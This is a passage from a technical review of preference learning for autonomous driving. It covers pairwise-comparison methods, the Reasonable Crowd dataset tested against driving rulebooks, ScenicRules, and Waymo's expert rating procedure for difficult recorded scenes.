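4. It multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that someone with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

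The chance in step 4 comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, with the weighted sum as each path's score. The score gap between paths A and B is then w·φ, where w is the list of weights and φ is A's list of features minus B's.

For step 2, Sadigh measured how much an answer rules out by the "volume removed", which is the share of the total probability that disappears in step 4 before rescaling. Because the person hasn't answered yet, the program calculates the volume that each of the two possible answers would remove and takes the smaller one. It then searches for the comparison that makes this guaranteed minimum as large as possible.

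### One answer worked through

Suppose there are only two features, speed and clearance from the other car, and four kinds of driver, all equally likely at first. Path A is 2 units faster than path B and has 2 units less clearance, so φ = (2, −2). The person chooses B.

| Kind of driver | Weight on speed | Weight on clearance | Score gap, A minus B | Chance of choosing B | Probability before | Probability after |
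|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 0.96 | 0.28 | 1.36 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Fairly hurried | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Fairly cautious | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Cautious | 0.28 | 0.96 | −1.36 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

For the cautious driver, the calculation is 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. The four products add up to 0.50, and dividing 0.20 by that total gives a probability of 0.40. The average weight on speed falls from 0.66 to 0.55, and the average weight on clearance rises from 0.66 to 0.77. The person could still be the hurried driver, because people sometimes choose the path that scores lower under their own weights.

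This comparison removes half the volume whichever path the person picks, and no comparison can guarantee more. If A were instead 2 units faster and had 2 units more clearance, about 93% of people would choose it, and that answer would remove only 7% of the volume.

### Questions that people can answer

Volume removal has a flaw when the two paths are identical. People then choose at random, so each answer has a probability of one half under every set of weights. By the definition above, the comparison removes half the volume, which is the maximum, even though the answer provides no information. To speed up the calculation, Sadigh used a simpler formula that removes volume only from weights inconsistent with the answer. This formula avoids the extreme case because it removes nothing when the paths are identical.

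Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) argued in *Asking Easy Questions* that a program that chooses questions only to reduce its own uncertainty may ask ones that are very hard for a person to answer. They proposed choosing questions by information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights once the program allows for unreliable answers.

For the four drivers, the comparison in the table has an information gain of about 0.15 bits. If the gaps in speed and clearance were three times as large, the gain would be about 0.55 bits, because each kind of driver would answer more consistently. The volume removed is one half in both cases, so choosing questions by that measure would not favor the clearer one. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) used information gain in its simulations for this reason.

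### Simulated users and the first real ones

Sadigh first tested her method on a simulated user with known weights. She scored each estimate by its angle to the true weights, from 0 for no relation to 1 for the same direction. Her method estimated the weights better than drawing scenes at random or choosing from a ready-made set of comparisons.

She also proved that choosing one question at a time removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy if it can ask about three times as many questions. The proof ignores errors from sampling the weights and from searching for the next comparison.

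These results measure how efficient the search is. The simulated user scores paths with a weighted sum of the same features the program uses, so the test can't show whether real people judge driving that way.

In the study with real people, each participant answered ten comparisons. The program started with the same reference distribution for everyone and adjusted it. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate driving based on their own learned weights, slightly altered weights and heavily altered weights. They tended to prefer the driving based on their learned weights.

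Most participants ended up with very similar weights, which Sadigh attributed to the limited features and simulator. She didn't claim that the cars had become personalized. The common starting point is another likely reason for the similarity, since ten answers can move a distribution only so far. Participants may have liked the learned driving mainly because the reference distribution already described sensible driving. Comparing each person's learned weights with another participant's would have been a better test of personalization.

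### Asking in batches

Constructing each comparison separately is slow. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, measured an average of 79.2 seconds per comparison in the driving task. At that rate, someone answering 150 comparisons would spend 3.3 hours waiting.

They prepared ten comparisons at a time from a pool of 500,000 random ones, which took about 5.5 seconds per comparison, or 14 minutes for 150. But the program then can't use the first nine answers in a batch to improve the tenth question. The theoretical guarantee also becomes ten times weaker, because the proof assumes that only the best question in each batch removes anything.

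The ten most informative comparisons tend to be nearly identical, so picking them doesn't work well. Bıyık and Sadigh's best method starts with the 200 most informative comparisons. It finds the two most alike, discards the less informative one, and repeats until ten are left.

Biyik and colleagues later replaced this with a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours varied sets. In its simplest form, the model gives two comparisons with information gains q₁ and q₂ and similarity s a joint probability proportional to

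(q₁q₂)² × (1 − s²)

If the comparisons are identical, their similarity s is 1 and the probability is zero. The last factor is 0.19 when s is 0.9 and 0.99 when s is 0.1. In tests with 100 simulated users, this method learned faster than the other batch methods in the driving task and three of the four other tasks.

There is less evidence from real people. Ten people aged 18 to 53 were told to aim for safe and efficient driving, and each answered 150 driving comparisons. Bıyık and Sadigh reported this study in 2018, and the 2024 paper reports it again. The comparisons came from the older batch method with volume removal, so the study doesn't show how well the newer method or information gain works with real people.

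After watching the results, the researchers judged that about 70 answers were enough to produce "safe and sensible driving". That number applies to one scene in which they fixed the car's speed and the program controlled only the steering, so it is evidence about avoiding the other car and staying on the road, but not much about how people trade safety against efficiency.

### The Driver simulator

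The driving task in these studies, often called Driver, is a two-dimensional simulator that shows a road from above, with the ego vehicle and one other car. In Sadigh's experiments, each path lasted five time steps. Short paths keep the search manageable because every extra step adds more actions for the program to choose.

The program fixes the other car's course before the person sees either path, so the car, like traffic in a replay, does not react. People's answers therefore show how they feel about the gap between the cars, but not about the trouble a sharp cut-in would cause.

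Traffic rules appear only through features such as speed and lane position. None of the five features represents a traffic light, right of way or a solid line, so the weights can't measure what people think of breaking those rules. Sadigh's speed feature also can't separate efficiency from obeying the limit. It squares the difference between the car's speed and the limit, so driving 10 km/h below the limit counts the same as 10 km/h above it. Someone who wants to drive as fast as the law allows could give different answers from someone who doesn't mind a little speeding, and no weight on this feature would explain those answers.

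Biyik and colleagues generated their pool by giving the car random actions, so many comparisons were between two bad drives. They argue that this is enough to learn the weights if the pool covers a wide range of feature values. This is true if a weighted sum correctly describes the person's preferences. Otherwise, weights that explain which of two bad drives someone dislikes less may not predict which of two good ones they would choose.

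### Asking which feature mattered

A person who picks a path often knows why, and a plain comparison doesn't record the reason. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a second question after each comparison: which feature was most responsible for the choice? They assumed that people tend to name the feature with the largest weighted difference between the two paths:

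P(feature f) ∝ exp(β × w_f × |φ_f|)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β measures how reliably the person answers. In the example with four drivers, suppose the person who chose B also says clearance was the reason. With β = 1, the cautious driver's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.53, and the hurried driver's falls from 0.10 to about 0.03.

Basu and colleagues used seven driving features, including a preference for the right-hand lane. They built a pool of 7,000 comparisons from 40 scenes and 19 plausible sets of weights. Each path was the best for some set of weights, so people chose between sensible driving styles instead of random movements. In simulations with 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 questions, adding the feature question brought the estimates closer to the true weights. The advantage remained when the simulated users made mistakes.

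To make those mistakes realistic, the researchers ran a pilot with a few real people. They estimated a reliability of 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons that came with a feature question. At those values, if one path leads by 0.5 points, people choose it 69% of the time in plain comparisons and 94% of the time when there is a feature question.

The program chose different comparisons in the two conditions, so this result doesn't prove that thinking about reasons makes people more reliable. When a feature question was to follow, the program tended to choose pairs of paths that differed in only a few respects, which are probably easier to judge. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show the same pairs with and without the feature question. Participants did feel that the extra question helped (average agreement 6.0 out of 7).

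Basu's doctoral thesis, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (2019), reports a later laboratory study in which each participant trained the car both ways. Most preferred the driving the program learned with feature questions. Basu also simulated users who could answer "I don't know" to the feature question. Allowing this answer improved learning, but learning became worse when the program tried to predict when users would give it.

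A feature question lists only the reasons its designer thought of. If someone rejects a path because the car wobbled, and the list has no feature for wobbling, they have to choose another feature or skip the question.

### Graded answers and learned features

A choice alone also doesn't show how strongly the person prefers the chosen option. In the example with four drivers, the cautious and the fairly cautious driver would both usually choose B, but the score gap is 1.36 for the cautious driver and 0.40 for the fairly cautious one. An answer of "B is much better" would suggest the cautious driver, and "B is slightly better" would suggest the fairly cautious one. The slider answers in Bıyık's thesis can record this difference.

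The extra information depends on how people use the slider. One person may push it to the end for every clear preference, while another does so only when one of the paths leads to a crash. If the program interprets slider positions the same way for both people, differences in how they use the slider will be treated as differences in their driving preferences.

Graded answers and feature questions don't help if the model is missing a feature that matters to the person. When two paths have the same value on every feature, φ is zero and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts an even split, whatever the weights. If someone always prefers one of the paths because it brakes more smoothly, more answers won't make the model fit that preference.

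In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) addressed this by keeping the hand-made features and adding new ones, calculated by a neural network trained on the answers to pairwise comparisons. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit curved relationships between features and score. The best speed can then lie in the middle of the range without the designer building that into the feature.

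Both approaches make the model more flexible but give up some of its simplicity. A few dozen answers were enough for a weighted sum of four features because the program had only four numbers to estimate. A learned feature is also harder to discuss with the person because it has no name. It makes sense to ask someone whether "distance to the other car" mattered, but not whether the third output of a neural network did.

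### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

Comparisons would be less necessary if a car could copy its owner's driving. Basu describes an experiment, first published in 2017, that tested whether people want this. Participants first completed a set of driving tasks in a simulator, on a track with 9.6 miles of road. In a second session, they compared automated cars with three driving styles: their own from the first session, which they weren't told was theirs, a more defensive one and a more aggressive one.

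Participants tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did, but they thought they were choosing their own style. The style they believed was theirs matched the one they liked and was only weakly related to how they had actually driven.

Training a car on a person's own driving would make it more aggressive than they want. Asking whether they want a car that drives like them would produce a misleading "yes", because they think they drive more carefully than they do. Asking them to compare examples of driving avoids both problems, since they only have to react to what they see.

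On Basu's scale of defensiveness, the defensive and aggressive cars were 2.2 to 2.6 points apart in three of the four tasks, but only about 0.5 apart in the first task. The participants were passengers in a simulator, so a defensive car couldn't make them late for work. On a real commute, they might accept more risk in return for speed, or less if they could feel the car brake.

### How much drivers differ

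There is little reason to learn each person's weights separately if everyone wants the same driving. In Bıyık and Sadigh's study, eight of the ten participants had very similar weights. The remaining two differed on collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the second regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed.

Only the first of these is clearly a difference in values. The second person may have misread the picture, a risk that Helou and colleagues also noted with their videos. The program can't distinguish these cases and records both as a lower weight on avoiding collisions. Its estimates of these two people's weights were also less certain than its estimates for the others. Everyone was told to aim for safe and efficient driving, which may have hidden other differences in values.

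Basu also looked for differences in the same person's preferences. Someone might first want the car to let another driver merge, then lose patience and want it to overtake. With separate comparisons, this change of mind would look like an unreliable answer. She therefore used linked comparisons, in which the second scene follows from the first, and estimated two sets of weights for each person.

The two sets didn't differ significantly for individual participants, so the study gave little support to the idea that people's preferences change in this way. Participants rated driving based on either set highly, and driving based on random weights lowest.

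Basu found that the weights for keeping to the centre of the lane and staying away from the road's edge varied widely across participants, while the weights for speed and avoiding collisions were very similar. People may have different tastes in lane position, but the same pattern could arise if most of them hardly cared about it. Their answers would then provide little information about those weights, and the estimates would vary by chance. Asking the same people the same questions on another day would help to settle this, because a real taste should produce similar weights both times.

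## Crowd comparisons tested against written driving rules

The simulator studies estimate what one person wants from a car, but a company that writes a rulebook needs to know whether its order of priorities matches what most people would choose. Helou and colleagues tested this at Motional, a self-driving car company, by collecting thousands of pairwise comparisons and checking a rulebook against them. They released the comparisons as a public dataset, the Reasonable Crowd. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) later used the same dataset to test a different rulebook.

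### The Reasonable Crowd dataset

The dataset contains 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic scenes, about six per scene. The researchers built some scenes by hand and selected others from those a traffic simulator generated. They looked for scenes that force a choice between rules, so the driving is much worse than on a normal trip. The car breaks four of the study's 14 rules in an average drive, and it breaks none in only about 4% of drives.

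The 65 annotators worked through Mechanical Turk. Each needed more than 3,000 approved tasks, an approval rating of at least 97% and more than 20,000 miles of self-reported driving experience in North America. They also had to pass a test of easy pairs. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs of videos, an average of 24 per pair and 624 per person.

This screening favours experienced drivers who work carefully, but it doesn't select for expertise in road safety. The answers are good evidence of what such drivers find reasonable, but weaker evidence of which path is less likely to cause a crash. Annotators judged only which driving was more reasonable, so each had to decide how much weight to give safety, courtesy and speed.

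The scenes cover a small part of everyday driving. The weather is always sunny, and there are only two maps, an urban one with four-way intersections and a small suburban one. There are no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles.

### Fourteen rules and their violation scores

The 14 rules fall into five groups.

- Collisions (two rules): avoid hitting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and avoid hitting vehicles. Both violation scores increase with the severity of the impact.
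- Clearance (six rules): keep a minimum distance from pedestrians on the road, pedestrians off the road, parked cars, and vehicles to the left, to the right and in front. For pedestrians, the required distance increases with the car's speed.
- Position (three rules): stay in the drivable area, on the correct side of the road and in lane.
- Consideration for others (two rules): slow down enough to acknowledge a pedestrian in the car's path, and yield to vehicles that have right of way.
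- Speed (one rule): stay under the limit.

Helou and colleagues suggest basing the speeding violation score on the square of the excess speed, added up over the drive. Driving 2 m/s over the limit for four seconds then counts the same as driving 4 m/s over it for one second, because 2² × 4 = 4² × 1. The lane rule counts every crossing of a lane boundary, even a legal one, so an ordinary lane change violates it.

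Motional's experts ranked 14 rules by importance without seeing the dataset. Collisions with vulnerable road users come first, followed by collisions with vehicles. The experts left four of the 91 possible pairs of rules unranked, including left clearance against right clearance. As in other rulebooks, the most important violation determines which of two paths is better.

### How often the rulebook matched the crowd

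Helou and colleagues first reduced the answers to one label per pair by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the drives and labelling the higher-scoring drive as better. A model is correct on a pair if it ranks the same drive higher, so random guessing would be correct half the time.

The rulebook could not rank 118 of the 1,682 pairs, mostly because the most serious violations were left clearance on one path and right clearance on the other. It matched the label on 78.9% of the remaining 1,564 pairs. The researchers trained a decision tree to rank the other 118 using a short series of yes-or-no tests on the violation scores. Together, the rulebook and the tree were correct on 78.4% of all pairs, which implies that the tree ranked roughly 70% of its 118 pairs correctly.

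The researchers also trained models without fixed priorities. Logistic regression, which gives each rule a weight, reached 79.1%. In the form they used, it is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of violations as each path's score. A random forest, which takes the majority vote of many decision trees, reached 82.3%. They always tested the learned models on scenes kept out of the training data.

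A priority order that experts wrote without seeing any votes therefore did about as well as weights fitted to thousands of them. The reported uncertainty of around 2.5 points for each model is much larger than the gap between the rulebook and logistic regression, and it also makes the size of the random forest's lead uncertain.

The median annotator agreed with the labels 84.1% of the time, and Helou and colleagues conclude that models using these rules can perform comparably to human annotators. But in their more direct comparison, on the pairs each annotator judged, 61% of annotators matched the labels better than the random forest did, and 76% did better than the rulebook with its tree. The annotators had a slight advantage because their own votes helped determine the labels.

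### Close votes and clear votes

Helou and colleagues measured agreement on a pair as the difference between the two vote counts divided by the total. The opening example, with ten votes to four, scores 6/14, or 0.43. The table converts their agreement bands into the majority's share of the vote.

| Majority's share of the vote | Pairs | Rulebook with tree | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
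| 50–60% | 180 | 57.4% | 54.3% | 60.9% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66.2% | 65.3% | 65.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72.4% | 70.6% | 75.7% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75.4% | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 86.8% | 90.4% | 93.3% |

All three models do little better than guessing on the closest votes, partly because the labels are noisy. If 24 people voted by tossing coins, the split would fall in the 50–60% band about 69% of the time, so a model that misses such a label may not have judged the driving wrongly.

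The learned models also tended to be less certain about pairs the annotators disagreed on. The correlation between a model's confidence and the annotators' agreement was 0.66 for logistic regression and 0.73 for the random forest. The training labels recorded only which drive was better, not how close the vote was, so the violation scores must carry some information about how hard a choice is for people.

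Close votes can come from carelessness, unclear pictures or real differences of opinion, and the dataset doesn't separate them. Helou and colleagues recommend that future annotators comment on each choice, which would help distinguish these causes.

*DriveJudge* (2026), a paper on judging driving with vision-language models, instead removed ambiguous pairs from another dataset. In many of the discarded pairs, both paths were safe and almost equivalent, such as a car that crept forward and one that stayed still, so a forced choice would only have added noise. Dropping such pairs is reasonable, but filtering by close votes alone would also drop pairs on which people hold firm and opposite views. Filtering also raises scores even when the rules haven't improved. The rulebook with its tree reaches 86.8% on Helou and colleagues' clearest pairs, so accuracy on a filtered dataset can't be compared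 with accuracy on a full one.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against the rulebook. Where at least nine in ten annotators agreed, the rulebook was wrong on about 13% of pairs (roughly 100 errors). Human inconsistency can't explain these errors, which make up more than a quarter of the rulebook's total. The random forest used the same 14 violation scores and made only half as many errors on these high-agreement pairs, so much of the fault must lie in how the rulebook combines the scores.

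### Hitting a pedestrian or hitting a car

In one pair, the ego vehicle hits another vehicle on the first path and a vulnerable road user on the second. Of 34 annotators, 29 judged the collision with the vehicle more reasonable. The rulebook also ranks the first path higher, because only the second breaks its highest-priority rule. But logistic regression and the random forest both ranked the collision with the person as better.

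A weighted sum can rank a path that hits a person above one that hits a car, even if it gives more weight to hitting people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weight is 2 for hitting a person and 1 for hitting a car. If the impact with the person scores 1 for severity and the impact with the car scores 5, the penalties are 2 and 5, so the path that hits the person ranks higher. Smaller violations on the same path, such as poor clearance, can also change the ranking.

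Fixed priorities rule this out for every pair, including kinds of pair that never appeared in the data. A learned model has no such guarantee, and accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since the random forest had the best overall score. More data of the same kind might not help much, because about 14% of the pairs already contained a collision. Helou and colleagues suggest giving those pairs more weight in training, but they say that how to build expert knowledge into learned models in general is still an open question.

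A large majority of the crowd agreed with the rulebook on this pair, so it is not evidence that the crowd's preferences are dangerous. The learned models failed to reproduce that choice. As a single example, the pair doesn't show how often the models made this kind of error.

The drawback of this guarantee is that any contact with a pedestrian ranks below any crash with a vehicle. A path that gently touches a pedestrian at walking pace would rank below one with a high-speed collision that could kill the people in both cars. Few people would defend that ranking, and nothing in this pair supports it.

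### A slight crossing or a close pass

In one pair, all 14 annotators preferred a slight crossing to the wrong side of the road over a close pass. Under Motional's rulebook, the close pass is better because staying on the correct side outranks clearance on the right. The vote therefore counts against strict priority. If the annotators had chosen at random, all 14 would have agreed about once in 8,000 tries.

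Swapping the two rules would correct this pair, but the car would then rank a long stretch in the oncoming lane above a pass that was a few centimetres too close. People seem to care about how far the car crosses and for how long. Similarly, the annotated examples in *DriveJudge* treat nudging over a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck as reasonable and staying in the opposite lane for too long as unreasonable.

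Helou and colleagues propose ignoring violations of the higher-priority rule that fall below a threshold learned from data. Motional's violation score for driving on the wrong side of the road already increases with the time spent there and the distance over the line, so the threshold could apply to that score. This approach is the fixed-threshold version of priority with tolerances, and it leaves the order of the rules unchanged.

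The unanimous vote also doesn't test whether avoiding collisions should be at the top of the rulebook, because neither path hits anything. Together, the two pairs support fixed priorities for the most serious violations and more flexibility for lesser ones.

In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues write traffic rules, with their order of priority, in a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. A program then uses a person's pairwise comparisons to find weights within those rules, so that the preferred paths satisfy them by a larger weighted margin. In a pilot study with a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, the method captured people's preferences about as well as existing methods and did notably better when safety was also considered. Two scenes are too few to show whether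 this would hold across scenes as varied as Motional's.

### Rules that measured the wrong thing

Some of the rulebook's disagreements with the crowd did not come from the order of the rules. In one pair, the car changed lanes in one path to keep away from a pedestrian beside the road, and in the other it stayed in its lane and passed closer than the required distance. All 14 annotators preferred staying in lane. Helou and colleagues concluded that people found the lane change too conservative and that the required distance may be too large.

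Another pair of paths revealed the opposite fault. Both passed too close to a pedestrian on the road, and the rulebook gave the slower path a larger violation score. But 33 of 34 annotators preferred the slower path. The researchers attributed this to the other car going much too fast, and suggested making the required distance increase more steeply with speed.

In a third pair, a pedestrian was on a crosswalk, and the rulebook had no rule about giving way there. The votes split 13 to 7. Helou and colleagues also found that the rulebook needed rules about comfort. They drew these lessons from the same votes they had used to test the rulebook, so showing that a revised version was better would require new comparisons.

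### ScenicRules

Chang and colleagues put some of these ideas into practice with 19 rules, including new ones for time to collision, keeping to the centre of the lane, progress and comfort. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to order 19 rules, so they sorted the rules into seven groups and ordered the groups. Every rule in a higher group outranks every rule in a lower one. The default order is:

1. safety-critical rules, which directly affect the safety of road users;
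2. road compliance, such as staying on the correct side;
3. safety-enhancing rules, which make traffic safer and smoother without preventing an immediate danger;
4. social interpretability, which makes the car's behaviour predictable to others;
5. precautionary measures against risks that could arise later;
6. progress and passenger comfort, two separate groups with the lowest priority.

Chang and colleagues tested the first five groups on the Reasonable Crowd. Their rulebook matched 80.9% of the labels, compared with 78.4% for Motional's rulebook and tree. The difference is again small relative to the uncertainty of about two points. Both studies used the same votes, so the result is not a replication. The teams behind the rulebooks are also connected, since Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn co-wrote both studies and Censi and colleagues' original paper on rulebooks.

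Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to variation between people, and they cite the median annotator's 84% as a sign that perfect agreement is unlikely. A model can exceed that figure because it only has to predict the group's combined judgement, which is steadier than any one person's. The random forest reached 93.3% on the clearest pairs. Motional's rulebook also got about a hundred near-unanimous pairs wrong, which suggests that rules can fail even where people hardly vary.

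### A single number for broken rules

Chang and colleagues also calculate an error value for testing planners. Each rule has a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules with lower priority, and the error value is the sum of the weights of the rules a drive breaks. In their example, the first rule has three rules below it, the second has two, and the last two share the lowest level, so the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A drive that breaks the first rule and one of the last two has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9.

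Powers of two preserve the priorities, since breaking the first rule adds 8 to the error value and breaking all the others adds only 6. The weights are much smaller than those needed for the rank-preserving rewards in the earlier example, because the error value depends only on whether a rule is broken. Drifting 5 centimetres into a clearance zone adds as much as drifting in by a metre. The error value is therefore unsuitable for choosing between two paths that break the same rules, and the software described in *Rulebooks*, a page of the ScenicRules benchmark's documentation, has a separate function for comparing paths.

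The researchers used the error value to test two planners in the MetaDrive simulator, one that followed a given path and one trained by reinforcement learning. The test included 200 common scenes and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California. In common scenes without pedestrians, the two planners had almost the same average error on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.127 for the path follower and 0.134 for the trained planner). In near-accidents without pedestrians, the trained planner's error was much lower (0.252 against 0.470).

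The program searched for conditions that would make each planner fail, so these averages don't describe normal driving. Depending on the planner and the type of scene, 77% to 99% of the runs broke at least one rule, so counting runs with any violation would barely distinguish the planners. No one watched these drives, so the ranking comes entirely from the formula.

### Small changes in how a rule is measured

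Chang and colleagues also tried different definitions of some rules while keeping the order fixed. Changing the definition for clearance to other vehicles had the largest effect. By default, the violation score is the largest violation at any moment of the drive. The alternative adds up the violations over the whole drive. If one path comes a metre too close for a single time step and another comes 0.3 metres too close for ten steps, the default scores are 1 and 0.3. The alternative scores are 1 and 3, so switching to the alternative makes the first path the better one.

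Switching to the sum lowered agreement with the crowd from 81.0% to 70.8% and changed the preferred path in 292 pairs. People's choices apparently depended more on the closest moment than on the total. This may be because a sum penalizes slow passing, which keeps the car beside the other vehicle for longer.

This ten-point drop is more than twice the gap between Motional's rulebook and the random forest. How a team measures violations can therefore matter more than whether it combines the scores with fixed priorities or learned weights. The default definitions had the highest agreement of the four sets compared. If that result influenced the choice of default, the rulebook would look slightly better than it is.

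Another variant classed vehicles as front, left or right by the ego vehicle's heading instead of its future path. The preferred path changed in only 171 pairs, but the rule that decided the comparison changed in 584. So in at least 413 pairs, about a quarter of the total, the preferred path stayed the same but the deciding rule changed. This weakens the main argument for rulebooks, which is that they explain their rankings. In those pairs the explanation, however clear, depended on a technical detail that did not affect the result.

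### Separate priorities for each scene

Chang and colleagues argue that the order of priorities should depend on the situation. Progress might rank above road compliance for an ambulance on duty, and keeping distance should rank higher for a car with weak brakes. They also cite a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle for comfort, although comfort ranks lowest in their default order.

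To test the idea, Chang and colleagues looked for the best order of the groups in each scene of the Reasonable Crowd. They kept the safety-critical group at the top and swapped pairs of the other groups whenever a swap increased agreement with the annotators. Accuracy rose to 85.08% when only neighbouring groups could swap, and to 85.97% when any two could. Trying every possible order also gave 85.97%. They conclude that human preferences depend on context.

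The tuned figures almost certainly come from the same votes that the program used for tuning. *Evaluation against Human Preferences*, another page of the ScenicRules documentation, describes the optimization as running on a training split. In the paper, however, Chang and colleagues describe such a split only for tuning the rules' thresholds, and they give no split or margin of error for the priorities. They also define the result of the full search as the best accuracy among all possible orders, so the accuracy they report is the one they used to pick the order.

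Choosing the order this way can't lower the accuracy, even if context has no effect. Four groups can be arranged in 24 ways, and each scene has only about 18 pairs. The five-point gain amounts to about 84 pairs, less than one extra pair per scene.

Chance could produce a gain of that size. If two orders disagree on four pairs in a scene and neither is better, each has an even chance of being right on each pair and gets two right on average. But if the researcher looks at the votes first and keeps the order that did better, the average rises to 2.75. That extra 0.75 pairs per scene would explain most of the reported improvement. The actual number of disputed pairs may be different, so this doesn't prove that the gain is illusory, but the figures aren't enough to establish that it is real.

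A fair test would tune the order on some pairs from a scene and check it on the others. The researchers did use separate data when they tuned thresholds such as the minimum clearance, and accuracy rose from 80.9% to 81.8%. This is the only improvement from tuning that they measured on new scenes, and it is smaller than its margin of error.

### Who caused the violation

A scene in which several pedestrians walk up close to the ego vehicle provides better evidence that context matters. The default rulebook ranks an evasive manoeuvre, such as changing lanes, higher than holding course because it puts clearance above predictability. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that people didn't hold the car responsible for the small gap, because the pedestrians had closed it. A clearance rule that measures only distance gives the same violation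 score regardless of who moved.

The tuned rulebook for this scene puts predictability above clearance. That produces the right answer here, but it would be a poor general rule, because the car would also hold its course when it was itself driving too close. Chang and colleagues suggest separating violations the car causes from those others cause. In Censi and colleagues' rulebook, collisions similarly counted as worse when the car was at fault.

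The annotators never gave their reasons, so responsibility is only one possible explanation. They may have disliked the sudden lane change or thought the distance was safe enough, as Helou and colleagues concluded about the pedestrian beside the road. To decide between these explanations, researchers could show two scenes with the same minimum distance between car and pedestrian, one where the pedestrian walks towards a slow car and one where the car drives towards a standing pedestrian. If responsibility matters, people should object more to the second scene.

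### Missing evidence on efficiency and traffic signals

Neither study measures how people trade efficiency against safety or the rules. Motional's rulebook has no rule about progress. In the example of the van blocking one side of the road, a car that waited at a safe distance would break none of the 14 rules, while a car that crossed the line would break at least two. Waiting would therefore rank higher under the rulebook, even if the van never moved. Annotators may have considered delays when deciding what was reasonable, but the models had no violation score for delay.

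Chang and colleagues have a progress rule but left it out of this test because of limitations in the dataset. They argue that including it would not have reduced accuracy because it ranks so low. A rule near the bottom matters only when two paths tie on almost everything above it, so including it there would also have revealed very little about efficiency. To learn more about efficiency, researchers would need pairs in which the quicker path is slightly less safe or breaks a minor rule, and a progress score they can move up and down the rule order.

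The evidence on rule adherence is also narrower than one would expect from the number of rules, covering only lanes, the correct side of the road, speed and yielding to other vehicles. The dataset has no traffic lights or stop signs, so it can't show whether people would accept a car rolling through a stop sign at an empty junction, or want it to cross a red light to let an ambulance pass.

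## Expert ratings of candidate paths in difficult recorded scenes

When Waymo's raters scored candidate paths for a dataset of difficult real scenes, they judged five things, including efficiency, which both tests on the Reasonable Crowd left out. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset and the rating procedure. It also defines the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), a metric that scores a planner's path by its closeness to paths that people have rated. The paper appeared in October 2025, some months after Waymo (2025) opened a public competition on the same scenes.

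### Rare scenes from real roads

The dataset in Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* contains 4,021 recordings of automated and manual driving, each 20 seconds long. Examples include a flock of birds, a deer at night and a car driving against the traffic at 70 mph. For each scene, a planner receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent positions and speeds, and a command to go left, right or straight. It has to propose a path for the next five seconds.

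Xu and colleagues sort the scenes into 11 types. Nine cover roadworks, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, debris and animals, special vehicles, and manoeuvres on single-lane and multi-lane roads. The other two are hand-picked "spotlight" scenes and a group for everything else.

To measure how rare such scenes are, the researchers searched about 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Automated filters kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%, and human reviewers accepted roughly 30% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the total. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the official competition rules, gives a figure ten times smaller, which these counts don't support.

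Because of this selection, the car has to respond to something in nearly every scene, so the ratings are weaker evidence of how people weigh a few seconds' delay on an ordinary street where nothing is going wrong.

### From 64 paths to three

The labelling has five steps.

1. A labeller watches the whole recording, decides what the car should do, and picks the critical moment. This is the earliest frame in which the event is visible, and the labeller notes the reason for choosing it.
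2. A model that predicts how vehicles move, such as Wayformer, generates up to 64 different paths from that moment.
3. A program groups the paths by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and samples from each group. It typically takes the leftmost, middle and rightmost paths, and usually keeps fewer than 12 in all.
4. A rater chooses three of these. At least one must be good driving, and the other two should be different manoeuvres that may be worse.
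5. The rater scores each of the three from 0 to 10.

Raters choose from paths the model generated and can't draw their own, so the best response never gets a score if it is missing from the final dozen paths. Xu and colleagues also made sure that the best path in every scene scored at least 6, the minimum they require for safe and feasible driving. They don't explain what happened when none of the dozen was good enough. Labellers may have discarded the scene or scored the least bad path generously.

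Raters also know more than the planner does, because they can move back and forth through the recording and see how each path would have fitted with what other road users actually did. If a child at the kerb stayed there, a fast pass may look harmless and braking may look needless, even though the planner had to choose without knowing what the child would do. Ratings made with hindsight can therefore favour a risk that happened to turn out well. To measure this effect, Waymo could ask a second group to rate the same paths with the recording stopped at the critical moment.

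### Five dimensions and a scale of deductions

Each path starts with 10 points, and the rater takes points off for faults.

| Dimension | What counts as a fault | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision, a near miss or another unsafe situation | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking traffic law, including the rules around emergency vehicles | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late to events | 2 |
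| Braking necessity | Unnecessary, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
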